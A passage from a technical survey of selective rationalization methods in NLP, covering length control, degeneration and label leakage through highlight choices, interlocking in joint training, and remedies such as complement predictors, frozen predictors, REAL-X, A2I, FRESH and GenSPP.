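The selector also works differently in training and in use. It draws masks at random during training, but most models drop the randomness afterwards so that the same text always gets the same highlight. If ten words each have a probability of 0.3, the predictor receives three of them on average during training, in varying combinations. In use, a model that keeps only words with a probability above 0.5 would select none of them, giving the predictor an input it rarely received in training. A selector avoids this problem if its probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. Lowering the temperature is not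 enough by itself, because it sharpens y without changing the probabilities.

The mismatch between training and use is worse without rounding. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) found REINFORCE quite unstable and switched to Gumbel-softmax with y itself as the mask. Their model selects whole sentences. The predictor received every sentence at some strength in training, but only the highest-scoring ones in use. *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) applies the same idea to small tiles of pathology images. It compares a soft mask of this kind with one that always selects exactly K tiles in training and passes the gradient straight through. The second mask gives the predictor the same number of tiles in training as in evaluation, though its gradient is still an approximation.

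### Fixing the length

Neither the original penalty per selected word nor the newer penalty for missing a target share guarantees the length of the selection. A selector can still miss the target whenever the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) uses the newer penalty and describes it as the method of most previous research.

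Bastings and colleagues let the training process adjust the penalty itself, with a technique called Lagrangian relaxation:

max over λ, min over both networks: prediction loss + λ × (expected share selected − target share)

λ rises while the selector picks too many words, which raises the penalty for each selected word, and falls when it picks too few. HardKuma makes this practical because the expected share of selected words has an exact formula. A word with the settings in the example above has a 0.157 chance of being left out, so it adds 0.843 to the expected number of selected words. The same researchers also tried Lagrangian relaxation with ordinary binary masks, but training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

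If the process settles, the average share across texts matches the target, though individual texts can be well above or below it. In the 2019 beer experiment, HardKuma selected exactly the percentages its developers asked for. Guerreiro and Martins, however, found that the method needed careful tuning for each dataset, and even then some runs selected no words at all. Over five runs on beer reviews with a target of 10%, the share selected ranged from 0% to 17%. The F1 score for agreement with the annotated sentences about look ranged from 0.00 to 0.90, with an average of 0.37. The method can therefore reach the 98.1% precision in the earlier paper when training goes well, but a developer might need several attempts.

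Paranjape and colleagues set the length through what they call a sparse prior. They choose a probability π in advance, such as 0.2 if they want a fifth of the sentences, and penalize each sentence's probability p for departing from it:

penalty = p × log(p/π) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

With π at 0.2, a sentence with a 90% chance of being selected incurs a penalty of 1.15, one with a 1% chance incurs 0.18, and one with a 20% chance incurs none. Minimizing the penalty alone would therefore give every sentence the same 20% chance, and the selector would not favor any sentence over another. The prediction error has to push the probabilities away from 0.2, and a larger weight on the penalty makes this harder.

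The researchers compared this with a penalty that applies only when the selection is longer than the target. They measured the average share of sentences each trained selector picked on five tasks from the ERASER collection.

| Task | Target | Penalty above the target | Sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 20% | 17% | 21% |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| Film reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% |
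| Yes-or-no questions | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Results of medical trials | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The sparse prior came within two percentage points every time. The other penalty stops working once the selection is short enough, so it can't raise the selection back up from 4%. The prior also led to more accurate labels on all five tasks, though by only 0.4 points for reading comprehension. It again controls an average, and the number of selected sentences varied more between texts than with the other penalty. In use, however, Paranjape and colleagues take the top π% of sentences in each text. That fixes the length of every rationale but discards what the selector has learned about which texts need more evidence.

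SPECTRA, the model that Guerreiro and Martins designed, builds the limit into the selection step and involves no random draws. The selector gives each word a score s. A further layer then finds the mask values z between 0 and 1 that maximize

Σ (sᵢ/T) × zᵢ + a bonus for adjacent selected words − ½ Σ zᵢ²

while keeping the sum of the mask values within a budget B. T is again a temperature. The squared term makes the best mask change gradually with the scores, so backpropagation can compute an exact gradient.

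Suppose four words have scores of 0.15, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.02, the budget is two words, and there is no bonus for adjacent words. At a temperature of 0.1, one of those used in training, the scores become 1.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The layer subtracts the same amount from each, here 0.25, and clips the results to between 0 and 1. This gives mask values of 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to two. In use, the temperature is 0.001, and the mask becomes 1, 1, 0 and 0. SPECTRA thus guarantees a maximum highlight length for every text, which neither the Lagrangian method nor the sparse prior does during training. But a mismatch between training and use remains, since the third word reaches the predictor at 35% strength in training and is removed in use.

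In the 2021 comparison, SPECTRA's five runs on beer reviews scored between 0.56 and 0.68 for agreement with the annotated sentences, a far narrower range than HardKuma's. SPECTRA averaged 0.61, and even a perfect selector would score about 0.7, because a 10% budget lets a model highlight only about half of the text about a beer's look. On hotel reviews, HardKuma agreed better with the annotations, scoring 0.52 against SPECTRA's 0.37. SPECTRA is also slower to train. One pass through the film-review training data took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for HardKuma.

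Guerreiro and Martins also varied the share of words that SPECTRA could select. A single run that selected only 2% of the words in each film review reached an F1 of 0.891 on the labels, almost the same as the 0.90 of a classifier that read the whole review. A few strong words may be enough to give the verdict. But limiting the number of words does not prevent degeneration, in which the selector encodes the verdict in its choice of words.

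## When the choice of words gives away the label

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu, Chang and colleagues imagine a selector that reads a whole review and works out its label. It then selects only the first word if the review is negative and only the last word if it is positive. The predictor can label every review correctly by checking which end of the text the word came from, even if the word is "the".

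This highlight explains nothing, yet it meets the usual requirements. It is sufficient, since

p(label | highlight) = p(label | full text)

and it could hardly be shorter. With the middle penalties from the beer experiment of Lei and colleagues, one word at the edge of a text adds 0.0009, a third of what the phrase "a real good lookin' beer" adds. If both lead to the same prediction, training favors the meaningless word.

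Yu and colleagues call it degeneration when the selector's choice of words gives away the label. Besides using word positions as a signal, a selector could pick a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor could then recover the label even if it received the selected words as a shortened text. The selector can only do this if it can predict the label itself, so the risk grows with its capability.

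To look for degeneration in the model of Lei et al., Yu and colleagues trained it on only the parts of beer reviews about appearance. They penalized selections of more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. In a favorable review of a beer with a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", the model selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these descriptions begin with the color, so the selector could have used some colors to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model labeled 76.4% of the development reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. The evidence for degeneration is only circumstantial, since drinkers may really prefer some colors.

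### How much a single word can convey

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the problem is general. Their Lemma 1 applies to a selector and predictor trained together, with a penalty that grows with the number of selected features (words in a text or pixels in an image). If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution selects at most one feature.

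The proof counts the masks available to the selector. With D features, it can select none of them or any single one, which gives D + 1 different masks. The selector can therefore classify the input itself and assign a different mask to each label, and the predictor can learn which mask stands for which label. The predictions are then perfect, and the penalty is for at most one feature. A solution that selects more features can't be more accurate and has a higher penalty.

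In a beer review of average length, 145 words, there are 146 ways to select at most one word and 10,586 ways to select at most two. Selecting at most one word is enough to encode a numerical rating as well as a yes-or-no label, because 146 evenly spaced values come within 0.0035 of any rating between 0 and 1. Many newer models penalize departures from a target share of selected words, but this doesn't remove the problem, because there are about 10¹⁹ ways to select 14 words out of 145.

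The lemma describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. It also assumes that the predictor can detect which features are missing, as it can when zeros or a special marker replace them.

Jethani and colleagues trained an existing method, L2X, on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. It labeled 96.0% of the test images correctly using one selected pixel from each, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that received whole images. One pixel can't show which of ten digits someone wrote, so its position must have conveyed the answer.

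The researchers confirmed this with EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images after removing each pixel with a probability of one half. These random masks had nothing to do with the digit, so EVAL-X could learn only from the pixels that remained. Given the pixels L2X had selected, it labeled 11.4% of the images correctly, which is about chance. A new classifier trained on L2X's own selections would not have exposed the problem, because it could have learned the same code.

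A selector can also fail to highlight a feature that it uses only to choose which other features to highlight. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If troponin is high, a heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selector can use the troponin level to choose between the scan and the X-ray and highlight only the one it chooses. The predictor can then infer whether troponin was high from which one it receives. On artificial data with such a feature, three jointly trained methods selected the feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

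### Signs of leakage in text

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether masks give away the label in text too. They trained a new classifier to predict a model's output from its mask, without any of the words. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for three kinds of model. A dash means they could not train a model successfully.

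| Texts | Chance | Lei et al. | Bastings et al. | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |
| News articles | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Newsgroup messages | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Medical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |

Most of the masks reveal something about the output, but a mask can do this even if the selector hasn't learned to encode the label. If reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end of negative reviews and at the start of positive ones, a selector that highlights the verdict will reveal the label through the position of the highlighted words. This may be why the classifier also beat chance with FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately. A mask also reveals the text's length, because it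 has one entry per word.

A second test helps rule out length as the explanation for the IMDB result. Jacovi and Goldberg counted the punctuation, capital letters and words in the highlights, and trained a classifier to predict the model's output from these counts. For the Lei model on IMDB, the classifier was right 57.8% of the time. With the same counts from the full reviews, including their length, it was right only 51.2% of the time. The highlights therefore contained a signal in their punctuation, capitals or length that was almost absent from the full reviews.

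Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanations" for highlights that carry information in ways a user would not expect, as part of a wider argument about what people take a highlight to mean. Their tests show that such signals are present and that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using them, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the tests don't prove it does.

Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accurate labels, so its selections were effectively random. They then trained a predictor on these selections to label the reviews as positive or negative about smell. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. When they gave the same words to a predictor trained on full reviews, it was right only about 58% of the time. They conclude that the first predictor had learned to rely on meaningless patterns.

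However, the first predictor did poorly on validation reviews, which suggests that it had memorized the training reviews. Ten percent of a typical review is about 14 words, which may be enough to identify it among some 30,000 others. This overfitting differs from the code in the example of the first and last words. That code would also work on new reviews, because the selector would read each one and signal its label. The experiment still shows how a predictor can reward a selector for poor choices early in training, which can lead to interlocking.

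The 58% probably also understates how much sentiment the random words contained, because the second predictor had never trained on scattered fragments. When Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on random selections of 10% of the words, it labeled 65.7% of reviews correctly for appearance, compared with 87.6% for full reviews.

### Predicting from the words left behind

In a degenerate highlight, the real evidence stays among the unselected words. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from those words. The selector is rewarded when the complement predictor does badly:

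L_g = max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

Here L_p is the predictor's error, L_c is the complement predictor's error, and h is the gap the developer wants between them. The selector minimizes the sum of L_p, a multiple of L_g, and the penalties for length and separate pieces. Suppose h is 0.4. If a highlight contains all the evidence, L_p might be 0.2 and L_c 0.6, so L_g is zero. If the selector picks the first or last word as a signal, L_p might fall to 0.05, but L_c might also fall to 0.2 because the complement predictor still receives the rest of the review. L_g is then 0.25.

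Yu and colleagues also built a selector that made degeneration more likely. A classifier first predicts the label from the full review, and the selector receives this label along with the text. The table shows results for beer appearance with 10% of the words selected.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei et al. | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Lei et al. with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% |
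| Selector given the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Selector given the predicted label, with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the selector a label raised accuracy almost to the level of a full-text classifier but lowered precision by 18 percentage points, as one would expect if the selector were passing the label on through its choice of words. The complement predictor restored nearly all the lost precision and lowered accuracy by only one point.

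The model in the last row of the table still left some evidence outside the highlight. Yu and colleagues hid the highlighted words from two people and asked them to guess the label from the rest. The two people guessed correctly 58.0% of the time with that model and 63.5% with the Lei model, where 50% would mean that no evidence remained. Yu and colleagues also proved that a highlight minimizes their loss if it is sufficient, short enough, and leaves little enough evidence in the other words. But a long review with evidence throughout may have no such highlight.

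The complement predictor does not keep irrelevant words out either, since a highlight that contains all the evidence can also contain a signal. In one example, the task was to identify how "software" and "company" were related in a sentence about someone working for a software company to pay off college loans. Yu and colleagues' model selected the relevant phrase but also "loans".

### Tying the predictor to the full text

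*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changes the design without adding a network by having the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part that turns words into embeddings. Each adds only a small final layer. The selector needs embeddings that distinguish informative words from uninformative ones in full reviews. Since the predictor uses the same encoder, it can't so easily develop a special response to hyphens or full stops. Sharing also makes the two parts learn at more similar speeds. In the ordinary design, the researchers got the best highlights when they trained the predictor at about a fifth of the selector's learning rate.

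They recreated the first-word code on real reviews. Before joint training, they taught the selector to pick the first word if a review belonged to one class and leave it out if it belonged to the other. They then trained the whole model to predict ratings for palate and used the F1 score to measure how well its highlights agreed with human annotations. When the selector's initial code was right about 75% of the time, the ordinary model scored 8.8, compared with 65.5 without this pretraining. FR's shared encoder gave it substantial protection, but its score still fell 16 points, from 67.0 to 51.0.

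The FR paper also contains a proof that the predictor gives the same output for any two highlights made up only of uninformative words. If that were always true, such highlights could not signal a label. The proof assumes that the model has fitted the data perfectly, and the paper lists this as a limitation. The proof also relies on the inference that two masks must be the same if they lead to the same prediction, but different masks can lead to the same prediction. The experiments support FR better than the theorem does, but their results don't carry over to every network. Liu, Niu and colleagues later built FR on BERT and got an F1 of only 26.4 for beer appearance.

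A second approach uses a predictor that has never encountered the selector's choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, first train a predictor on full reviews and then freeze it, so that it can no longer change. During the main training, their model, DAR, minimizes

error of the normal predictor on the highlight + error of the frozen predictor on the highlight + penalties for length and separate pieces

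The normal predictor might learn to treat a full stop as a sign of "positive", but the frozen one can't, so the selector has to pick words that lead both predictors to the right label.

The researchers developed DAR after testing predictors trained only on highlights on full hotel reviews. Both predictors did well on highlights, but on full reviews the cleanliness predictor labeled every review negative, and the service predictor recognized just 1% of the positive reviews. This gap is consistent with degeneration, but the sudden change in input length could explain some of it.

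DAR improved highlights most with BERT. For beer appearance, F1 rose from 20.5 with the ordinary model, which selected 16% of the words, to 72.8 with DAR, which selected 19%. But DAR still relies on a frozen predictor trained on full reviews, and the predictor's output for a few isolated words may not reliably measure the evidence in them. The predictor also passes on any misleading correlations it learned from the full reviews, such as between words about smell and the rating for look.

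### Random masks and selection without leakage

Jethani and colleagues turned their test into a training method, REAL-X. Its predictor trains only on random masks, which keep each feature with probability one half. The selector then learns to pick a small set of features that leads this predictor to the right label. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so those choices can't become an arbitrary code for the label.

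REAL-X's accuracy on the digit images was 93.8% when measured by its own predictor and 86.7% when measured by EVAL-X. The other three methods scored between 11.4% and 56.9% by EVAL-X. This comparison favors REAL-X because its predictor is trained the same way as EVAL-X. Two radiologists provided more independent support by ranking the four methods' highlights on 50 chest X-rays according to whether the highlights showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

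Jethani and colleagues did not test REAL-X on text, where short highlights could cause problems. A random mask keeps about 73 words of a 145-word review and almost never fewer than 50. The predictor would therefore be trained on practically no inputs as short as a 14-word highlight, and its outputs for such highlights would be extrapolations. EVAL-X would have the same weakness when used to test them.

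REAL-X also doesn't prevent a subtler kind of leakage. Suppose a positive review contains one compliment among several complaints. A selector that has inferred the label can highlight only the compliment, and the predictor will then give the right output for a reason that looks sensible. But the selector needed the rest of the review to choose the compliment over the complaints, and the highlight doesn't show that dependence.

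Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, define leakage in a way that covers this case. A selector has no label leakage if

p(label | selected features) = p(label | selected features, and the selector chose them)

Label leakage occurs when knowing that the selector chose certain features reveals more about the label than the values of those features do alone. Feature leakage occurs when that knowledge reveals more about the values of the unselected features. The researchers proved that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends on the selected features alone. The selector of Lei et al. does not meet this condition by design, because it reads the whole review before choosing any word.

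The smallest example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum. The selector shows the first feature if both are 1, the second if exactly one of them is 1, and neither if both are 0. A predictor that uses this rule gets every sum right from an average of 0.75 features, although adding two unknown numbers should require both.

In a larger test, Oosterhuis and colleagues used ten such features and calculated the lowest error that any selector could achieve without leakage for each number of selected features. REAL-X and three other methods all had errors below this limit, so all four must leak.

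SUWR, the method Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, selects features in steps. At each step it uses only the features it has already selected to decide whether to stop or add more, and it can never remove one. This guarantees that there is no leakage, but on a beer review SUWR would have to pick the position of its first word before reading anything, and then decide where to look next from that word alone. It also has to run the selection network again at every step. The researchers tested it on artificial data and on images of digits and clothing, where it was more accurate than REAL-X. They did not test it on text, where evidence can appear almost anywhere and SUWR is likely to select several useless words before it finds any.

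### Attacking the predictor

A2I, the method of Liu, Niu and colleagues, looks for the code and then trains the predictor to ignore it. It adds an attacker, a second selector that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and the predictor will label the review positive. If the predictor relies on real praise instead, the attack is harder, because many negative reviews contain none.

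The two sides train in turn. The attacker learns to select words that minimize the predictor's error, measured against the wrong label. The predictor learns to predict the correct label from the normal selector's highlights, and to give each label a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's words.

With about 10% of the words selected, A2I raised the F1 score for beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8. It raised F1 in all nine beer settings (three aspects at three highlight lengths), though in one of them the gain was only 0.9 points. Adding the attacker to FR with BERT raised F1 for appearance from 26.4 to 33.6, which is still poor.

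The researchers also measured how often the attacker reversed the label. They describe its success rate as remarkably high against the ordinary model, but against a model trained with A2I it was around 50%, which is what random labels would give. The drop shows that the predictor became harder to fool. The high rate against the ordinary model doesn't prove that this model relied on punctuation, because many beer reviews praise one aspect and criticize another, and the attacker could have succeeded with genuine opinions about the wrong aspect.

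Mixed reviews also raise the concern that A2I will teach the predictor to ignore real evidence. Liu, Niu and colleagues calculate that the predictor's confidence in a piece of praise settles at

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

where P₁ is the share of positive reviews that contain the praise and P₂ is the share of negative reviews that do. If these are 80% and 20%, the confidence is 90%. It stays at 75% or above as long as the praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

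The same formula suggests a limit to the method, though. Full stops are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. If the selector picks them only from positive reviews, the predictor's confidence settles at 75%, which is still enough to give the right label. The attacker makes this code less rewarding than real praise, so training favours praise, but the code can still convey the label.

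All the text experiments with A2I used a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that an improvement across many datasets and highlight lengths makes up for this. That consistency is some evidence that the improvement is real, but it can't show how much any one score would change with another seed. The change can be large, as it was when Guerreiro and Martins ran HardKuma repeatedly. The nine-point gain could therefore be much smaller, or larger, in a second run.

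## Early mistakes that joint training keeps, and ways to train the parts apart

When a selector and predictor train together, the predictor learns from whatever words the selector picks early on. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) shows that a bad start can become permanent, a problem called interlocking. Suppose the selector has to choose one of two sentences in a text, and the first is better evidence for the label, but the selector begins by choosing the second every time. The predictor then trains only on second sentences, so if the selector now tries a first sentence, the predictor predicts poorly and the loss goes up. Training therefore makes the selector less likely to try a first sentence again, and the predictor keeps learning from second sentences.

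The paper illustrates it with invented losses:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

A model in the bottom right corner has a loss of 2. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. The model can reach a loss of 1 only if both change.

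Changing them gradually doesn't help either. Suppose the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, and training always finds the better of the two predictors for that p. The expected loss is then the smaller of

1 × p + 20 × (1 − p) and 10 × p + 2 × (1 − p)

This is 2 when p is 0, rises to 7.3 when p is two thirds, and falls to 1 when p is 1. Gradient descent only goes downhill, so a selector that starts out picking the better sentence 60% of the time would end up never picking it.

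Yu and colleagues proved that the loss is always concave in the selector's probabilities, so it can bulge upwards between two solutions but never sag. With a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in p. Choosing the best predictor for each p means taking the lowest of these lines, and the result can only bend downwards. However, a straight line is also concave. If one predictor could read both sentences equally well, the loss would fall steadily from 2 to 1 and there would be no trap. The theorem shows that traps can exist, but experiments are needed to find out how often training gets stuck in them.

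Interlocking is easy to confuse with degeneration because both can produce a poor highlight beside a correct label. In degeneration, the selector predicts the label and encodes it in trivial words, and this code may have the lowest loss of any solution. Interlocking doesn't require a code. The selected words may be real but weak evidence, and a solution with lower loss exists that training hasn't reached. Better optimization would fix interlocking but could make degeneration more likely. Some papers use these terms differently. For example, *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) uses "degeneration" for any poor highlight that training rewards, and "failure" for a code.

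### Causing it on purpose

To produce interlocking, Yu and colleagues trained a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, then trained it jointly with a new selector that picked one sentence per review. First sentences are usually about the beer's look, and only 0.5% of those in the test reviews contain the annotated evidence about smell.

After 10 rounds of this pretraining, the ordinary model mostly recovered. It picked the first sentence in 14.5% of reviews, and its highlights for smell had an F1 of 61.5. After 20 rounds, it picked the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews, and F1 fell to 11.0. For palate, it picked the first sentence every time after 20 rounds. It still labeled 75.6% of the reviews correctly, probably because ratings for look and palate are correlated. A developer who checked only label accuracy could easily miss the problem.

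A milder version occurs without any sabotage. When the researchers trained the ordinary model on smell or palate, it picked the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during each of the first seven rounds.

### Remedies within joint training

A2R, the model that Yu and colleagues propose, has two predictors. The selector gives every sentence a weight, and the weights add up to one. One predictor receives the whole text with each sentence scaled by its weight, and the other receives only the sentence with the highest weight. The selector learns by minimizing

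error of the soft-attention predictor + λ × disagreement between the two predictors

The soft-attention predictor lets the selector escape the trap. Even if the better sentence has a weight of only 0.1, this predictor receives some of its information and can learn to use it. The selector can then lower the error by raising that weight. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the loss with soft attention has no separate low points where training can get stuck. But the loss is usually lowest when both sentences get some weight, since two sentences contain more information than one, and the worse sentence may get the larger weight. The disagreement term therefore pushes the selector towards weights for which one sentence alone leads to the same output. After training, the developer discards the soft-attention predictor.

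After 20 rounds of misleading pretraining, A2R had an F1 of 46.3 for smell, compared with 11.0 for the ordinary model. For palate, both scored 0.6. The researchers then set λ to zero, so that the selector learned from soft attention alone. According to their theory, this should prevent interlocking, but F1 was still only 2.2. They suggest that the pretrained predictor may have become so confident that its gradients almost vanished, a problem that a better-shaped loss can't fix.

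With normal training, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for look, where the researchers had seen no severe interlocking. This supports their explanation of the gains. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R isn't guaranteed to prevent interlocking and needs a developer to tune λ. The tuning seems manageable, since A2R worked reasonably well with any λ between 0.1 and 2.

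A simpler remedy is to make the predictor learn more slowly. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the two parts different learning rates, which Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, describe as a way to reduce overfitting to the selected words. In the two-sentence example, a slow predictor would still be about equally bad at both sentences after a few early selections, so the selector could try the better one without a large penalty. However, different learning rates change only the path that training takes, so it can still end at the poor solution.

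Hu and Yu add a guidance module, a separate classifier that reads the full text and gives each word a weight. They divide each weight by the average and cap the result at 1, so weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become targets of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4. Early in training, the selector learns to match these targets. They gradually replace this objective with a second one, which trains the predictor's output from the highlight to match the guidance module's output from the full text. They also add random noise to the weights, which makes it harder for the selector's choices to become a code. The guidance module trains only on its own errors, so a bad selector can't affect it, and they remove it after training.

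In a version of the test with 20 rounds of misleading pretraining, the model with the guidance module scored 59.0 for palate, compared with 52.9 for FR, whose selector and predictor share an encoder. In normal training, it had a higher F1 than FR for look (84.0 versus 82.8) and smell (76.6 versus 73.4) but a lower one for palate (65.2 versus 67.0). Its F1 for smell fell to 65.3 without the word targets and to 69.2 without the matching of outputs.

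Hu and Yu also pretrained the selector to signal the label by including or omitting the first word. When this signal matched the label for about 70% of reviews, their model reached an F1 of 50.4 for palate, while FR scored 0.4. At 75%, their model scored only 1.1, so guidance can correct a moderately bad initial selector but not a very bad one.

### Stronger language models made it worse

One might expect a network that understands text better to choose better words. Liu, Niu and colleagues report F1 scores for FR with a small recurrent network and with BERT, each selecting about 10% of the words:

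| Aspect | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Look | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| Smell | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| Palate | 60.2 | 30.9 |

The settings don't fully match, because for the BERT runs the researchers dropped the penalty that favors connected phrases to follow an earlier paper's setup. The annotators marked whole sentences, so more scattered selections could account for some of the drop.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for smell. Replacing a three-layer recurrent network with BERT lowered F1 from 44.9 to 32.0 for the ordinary model and from 53.7 to 39.5 for FR. But elsewhere the paper credits identical BERT scores to an earlier publication, so this comparison isn't fully controlled either. The guidance module's F1 also fell, from 56.5 to 38.4, and its BERT score was not borrowed.

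Yuan and colleagues blame the way transformers mix information between words, which makes the embeddings within a text much alike by the last layer. They added up how much the embeddings vary in each dimension and found that, in BERT and two related models, the total was much smaller in the last layer than in earlier ones. A selector that works from the last layer therefore has trouble telling "creamy" from "the", and a powerful predictor can then fit itself to whatever the selector picks.

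They also counted reviews where BERT's label was correct although the highlight covered at most 20% of the annotated words and consisted largely of punctuation, articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions. This happened in 47.7% of test reviews if "largely" means at least 30%, and in 12.4% with a threshold of 50%. The 30% threshold is too low to show much, since a third of the words in "the head is thick and creamy" are articles or conjunctions.

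PLMR splits BERT's 12 layers in two. The first seven form the selector, so it chooses words before their embeddings become too similar, and the last five form the predictor. The sixth and seventh layers also remove words in two steps, which keeps irrelevant words from mixing further with the rest. The predictor learns from both the full text and the highlight, and an extra loss term penalizes highlights that lead to larger errors than the full text.

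With 10% of the words selected, PLMR scored 56.8 for look, 64.0 for smell and 50.2 for palate, while the best earlier BERT method scored 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1. Without the extra term, PLMR still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1, so most of the improvement came from where and how it selects words. Larger models made little difference. With about 20% selected, replacing the 12-layer BERT with the 24-layer version lowered F1 for look from 89.0 to 88.3, but the same change with RoBERTa, a related model, raised it from 87.5 to 89.0.

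The split may make the highlighted words a less faithful explanation. In the paper's equations, the predictor's input is the selected words, but the later layers of BERT normally receive the output of the earlier ones. If PLMR works that way, the embedding of each selected word already contains information from the rest of the review, so the predictor can still use information from the hidden words.

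### Training the parts one after the other

A predictor can't reinforce a selector's mistakes if the selector has already finished learning. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, apply this idea in FRESH, which has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on full texts.
2. Score each word by its importance to that classifier, using attention weights, gradients or any other method.
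3. Cut each text down to a fixed number of words, either those with the highest scores or the connected stretch with the highest total.
4. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts alone.

Suppose the words in "poured thick foam but smelled stale" have scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and the limit is two words. Taking the two highest-scoring words gives "thick" and "stale", while taking the two consecutive words with the highest total gives "smelled stale". A developer can also train a separate selector to reproduce these selections, but this improved results only when the researchers added human highlights, and then only slightly and on one of two datasets.

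The table shows how well each model predicted the labels, measured by F1 averaged over the labels. It gives the best variant of each method on each dataset, and all the variants shown use BERT or a closely related model.

| Texts (share of words kept) | Full text | Lei et al. | Bastings et al. | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News articles (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
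| Medical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Much of FRESH's advantage comes from its more consistent results across runs. On sentences from film reviews, the jointly trained Lei model's runs scored from 0.47 to 0.84, and FRESH's from 0.80 to 0.82. The Lei model's best run beat every FRESH run, but getting a run that good depended on luck.

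Jain and colleagues also asked people to label texts from the highlights alone. With connected highlights from film reviews, people were right 92% of the time for FRESH and 88% for the Lei model. But they were also right 84% of the time with random stretches of the same length, so any stretch covering 30% of a film review is usually enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

FRESH's highlights explain the second classifier in the limited sense that it received no other words. They don't explain the first classifier, because FRESH works even with scores that misrepresent how that classifier reached its output. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't readily show why it selected those words or how the second classifier uses them. Because the classifiers are trained in sequence, the second one's errors are never used to improve the selection, so FRESH keeps the wrong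 words if the first classifier scores them highly.

Ruggeri and Signorelli's method, GenSPP, restores this feedback without joint training. It starts with a population of random selectors. It freezes each one, trains a predictor from scratch on its selections, and scores the pair on accuracy and on the length and connectedness of the highlights. It then combines and randomly alters the better selectors to make the next generation. No selector benefits from a predictor that has adapted to an earlier selector's mistakes.

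GenSPP and the guidance module were both tested on labelling social media posts of up to 30 words as either normal or hateful/offensive. GenSPP's highlights had a higher F1 (42.6 versus 36.2), but its labels had a lower one (69.7 versus 73.9), and a run took about 78 minutes instead of 4. GenSPP also learned to select nothing from normal posts. Ruggeri and Signorelli present this as useful flexibility, but it means that the selector can classify the text itself and pass the label to the predictor through an empty highlight, even though the method removes interlocking.

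### One model in every role

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) replaces the selector, predictor and complement predictor of earlier work with a single transformer. The transformer reads the full text once and outputs a label and a mask value between 0 and 1 for each combination of word and possible label. A text that belongs to two categories can therefore have a different highlight for each.

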